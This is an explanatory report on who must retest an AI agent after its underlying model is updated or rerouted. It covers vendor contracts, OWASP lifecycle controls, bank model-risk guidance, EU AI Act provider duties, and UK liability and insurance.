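OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement lets the company update its services periodically and requires it to notify the customer only if an update "materially reduces" the services' functionality. The customer then has five business days to give thirty days' notice that it is leaving. The five-day limit still appears in the August 2026 copy archived in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

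Five business days would be enough for a replay and perhaps a week of shadow running. So about a month before its 37-day trial ended, the retailer would have to decide whether to leave. If it left, it would have 30 days to qualify another vendor's model, which is also too short for the full trial. It would also immediately owe any unpaid minimum spending commitment, unless its departure counted as termination for cause.

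Many regressions would not trigger a notice. If a vendor made a change like the one from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 under an existing model name, it could point to better average scores and plausibly say it had improved the service.

OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. A customer could argue that this documentation includes the published notice periods for retiring models, but relying on that argument would be risky. Otherwise, OpenAI provides the services "as is", with no promise that they are fit for a particular use. The customer is "solely responsible" for evaluating whether the output is accurate and appropriate for its purpose. OpenAI can change beta services at any time without notice and accepts no liability for them.

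The agreement also caps OpenAI's total liability, with exceptions such as gross negligence, at what the customer paid it in the previous twelve months. Suppose the retailer pays $6,000 a year, and a changed model starts approving 30 invalid claims a day at $30 each. The losses would pass the cap within a week, and the retailer would still have to prove that OpenAI had broken the agreement. If someone else brings a claim over an application the retailer built, the retailer has to cover OpenAI's costs.

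Anthropic's January 2024 commercial terms make the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit its use, "including where human review is appropriate". The same wording appears in its terms for US government agencies and in its *K12 Terms* for schools. So a retailer that lets a new Claude model keep the old one's permissions has itself decided how much human review the new model gets, even if it did so without thinking about it.

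The contracts help protect replay suites. OpenAI may not use customers' content to improve its services unless they explicitly agree, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* describes a similar ban on training. A retailer's past refunds should therefore stay out of the next model's training data unless the retailer opts in.

A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. The most useful for earned autonomy would be notice of every change to the model or its routing, access to the old version until the trial of the new one ends, and a right to cancel the contract if the new version fails. A small retailer probably can't get these from OpenAI or Google, but it may be able to get some of them from the vendor that sells it a finished agent.

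### OWASP's controls for hosted models

Security standards come closer to requiring a retest. OWASP, a nonprofit community that writes software-security guidance, addresses hosted models in its AI Security Verification Standard. The relevant chapter, *C03 Model Lifecycle Management*, warns that these models "may change behavior without notice". Its controls apply when an organisation doesn't control the model's weights. Level 3 is the strictest:

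| Level | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| 1 | List each hosted model, with its provider, endpoint, identifier, any available version number, and any fallback or routing arrangements |
| 2 | Repeat the security evaluation after a change of model, version or routing, before continuing to use it in high-risk workflows |
| 2 | Log the exact model identifier that the provider returns, or record that it returned none |
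| 3 | In high-assurance systems, stop or require explicit approval if the provider reveals too little to verify the model or its changes |

The standard's Japanese edition, *Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, prints the full wording of the last two controls in English.

These controls would have helped when Google rerouted requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The inventory would have shown which agents used the model, and the Level 2 rule would have required a new security evaluation for any high-risk workflow. Logging model identifiers would have revealed the switch only if Google's responses identified the model actually used.

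A security evaluation may not test ordinary accuracy, though. The new model could resist every hidden instruction and still calculate partial refunds wrongly. The retailer also has to decide whether refunds are a high-risk workflow. If not, the standard doesn't require a retest at Level 2. OWASP can't make anyone follow its standard, although a customer or insurer could demand compliance in a contract.

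Other measures in the chapter resemble the staged release described earlier. At Level 2, a new version should reach live use gradually and be rolled back automatically if it exceeds an agreed error rate. At Level 3, a failed validation should block deployment unless a named, authorised person approves an exception and records the business reason.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* have auditors check that a vendor's audit policies include automated model updates and retraining, and that the vendor has an independent assessment at least once a year. Such an audit can show whether the vendor manages updates carefully, but not whether a particular update suits the retailer. AIUC-1 applies more directly to the agent. It requires certified companies to test a change of model before deployment, but certification is voluntary.

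### Guidance for banks

Banks have long had to think about models they buy from vendors. In the United States, the main guidance was SR 11-7, issued in 2011, until the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance recommends that banks validate vendors' models, using their own staff or outsiders, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. Banks should then compare the model's output with real outcomes to check that the model remains accurate and fit for its purpose. How often a bank validates a model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The refund agent's temporary $50 limit applies the same principle.

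A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Suppose a bank buys a conventional statistical model that scores transactions for fraud, and an AI agent reads the score and decides whether to freeze the account. The guidance covers the model but not the agent, so the bank has to choose suitable controls for the agent under its general risk management.

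Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates US national banks, announces a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that bankers have to work out the rules for agents themselves until the regulators go further.

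British guidance is broader. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The regulator asks these banks to hold vendors' models to the same validation standards as their own, validate how they use those models and monitor the results. The guidance's definition of a model includes systems with qualitative output, so it could cover an agent built on a language model. A British bank would therefore find it harder than an American one to argue that a new model in its agent falls outside the guidance.

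### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. For uses such as hiring, these duties begin in December 2027. If a company buys an agent that screens job applicants, the agent's vendor is the provider. The vendor has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, manage later modifications and monitor how the system performs in use.

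The company, as the deployer, has lighter duties. Under Article 26, it must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor its work and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the company has reason to think the agent presents a serious risk, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. Article 26 doesn't specifically require the company to replay past cases after a model update.

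A deployer can become the provider, however. Article 25 gives three ways this can happen:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The duties therefore depend on who replaces the model. If the agent vendor replaces it, the vendor must determine whether the change is substantial and needs a new conformity assessment. A change the vendor planned for in the first assessment may not need a new one. If the company selects a different model in the agent's settings, it may become the provider and take on that work. The original vendor would then no longer count as the provider of that system, but would generally have to supply information and reasonable technical access.

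The Act is less clear about who counts as the provider when a model vendor reroutes requests without the agent vendor's involvement. Article 25 also covers any "other third party" that substantially modifies a system, so someone could argue that the model vendor has become the provider. But the agent vendor seems more likely to be the provider, since it must keep monitoring its product and correct it if it no longer complies.

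A company that builds its own hiring agent on a rented model is usually both provider and deployer, so it can't pass the provider's work to an agent vendor. The Act does entitle it to some help from the model vendor. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Article 53 also requires vendors of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date for companies that build on them. Better documentation would help the company choose its tests, but the company would still have to run them.

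### US audit laws and the White House accord

American measures focus on the companies that train models. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit might help every customer by finding that a vendor releases updates carelessly, but it would not examine how a retailer's agent handles partial refunds with the new model. A vendor could also release and replace several models between audits.

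California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of auditors. A deployer that wants an outside check could use it to find an auditor, but the register does not by itself require anyone to have an updated agent audited.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that six technology companies had signed it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at those companies. These could improve how a vendor manages its models in general, but they do not give the retailer a test of its own agent or a right to demand one.

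### Liability for an untested update

A company can be liable for harm even if no rule required it to run a particular test. shyanming claims that England's "judicial statement on AI liability" made liability depend on the autonomy granted and the supervision exercised. The claim is only partly right. Its source is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues.

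The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the statement on 7 July 2026. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it. 5RB's *Liability for AI Harms Legal Statement published* calls the taskforce "industry-led". The statement is not a judgment, and Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* says it doesn't bind the courts but is likely to be influential.

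According to a passage quoted by Pinsent Masons, a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI system causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on the system's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and the supervision that is "exercised or should have been exercised" over it.

shyanming's version leaves out "should have been", which is the part that matters most after a model update. Suppose the retailer switches models, keeps the $500 limit and runs no tests, and the agent then harms a customer. The retailer could not defend itself merely by showing that it had followed its usual level of supervision, because the customer could argue that an untested model needed more. The old model's good record would be a weak answer. It would also be hard to call the failure unforeseeable after so many published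 examples of regressions.

A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce expects contracts to determine most liability between companies in the AI supply chain. Where no contract applies, the main basis for a claim is negligence, which requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and foreseeable loss caused by that failure. The taskforce thinks a developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, which leaves agent vendors and deployers more exposed to liability. A&O Shearman calls them the "squeezed middle", because an agent vendor may be unable to exclude its liability to customers or recover the cost from the model vendor.

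A vendor that updates its agent to fix known risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. This could discourage vendors from fixing faults, but A&O Shearman thinks leaving a known fault in place will usually be riskier than updating. If the retailer sues the vendor over a loss, a court could reduce its damages for ignoring instructions or failing to step in when errors first appeared.

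Good records could decide such a case. If a company failed to keep relevant information, a court may draw inferences against it or treat the other side's evidence more generously. The taskforce also suggests simulations could help establish what caused the harm, for example by comparing results under different inputs or guardrails. A retailer can't run that comparison on a model its vendor has retired, which is another reason to keep replay records for both versions.

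Liability without fault is narrower. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, it generally applies only when AI is part of a physical product, though the Law Commission is reviewing how the Act treats software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, does cover software, including defects introduced by updates the manufacturer controls. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a refund that an agent wrongly refused.

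### What insurance might cover

US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker. The growth was from a low base, since few companies used generative AI in 2021. The report also found significant gaps in standard insurance policies, so a retailer's ordinary business insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes.

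Public information about how insurers treat a change of model is scarce. In Britain, the Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to present its risks fairly before it takes out or renews a policy. If a retailer has told its insurer that staff approve every refund, and then gives its agent permission to pay refunds, it should correct that statement at renewal. Whether it must report a new model during the policy year depends mainly on the policy's wording. The retailer should get written answers on whether cover continues after both planned and unannounced model changes, and on how much human review the insurer has assumed.

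### Updates that nobody has to test

The main rules leave these positions in late 2026:

| Update | Who has to test it |
|---|---|
| A retailer moves its refund agent to a new model | No specific duty, but the contract leaves evaluation to the retailer |
| A model vendor reroutes the refund agent's requests | No specific duty, and the retailer may not know |
| An agent vendor certified under AIUC-1 changes the model | The agent vendor, before deployment |
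| An agent vendor changes the model in a hiring agent sold in the EU | The agent vendor, from December 2027, if the change is substantial |
| An employer substantially modifies such an agent by changing its model | The employer, from December 2027, as the new provider |
| A US bank receives a new version of a vendor's statistical model | The bank should validate it, but the guidance is not enforceable |
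| A US bank puts a new model into an AI agent | The bank decides under its general risk management |

For most agents, the burden falls on the deployer because it chose to let the agent act and will have to explain that choice if something goes wrong. A prudent deployer will therefore test planned updates. Unannounced changes are harder to handle because the vendor usually has no duty to disclose them. The retailer can catch some of them with a policy of running replays regularly and suspending the agent automatically when the model identifier changes.
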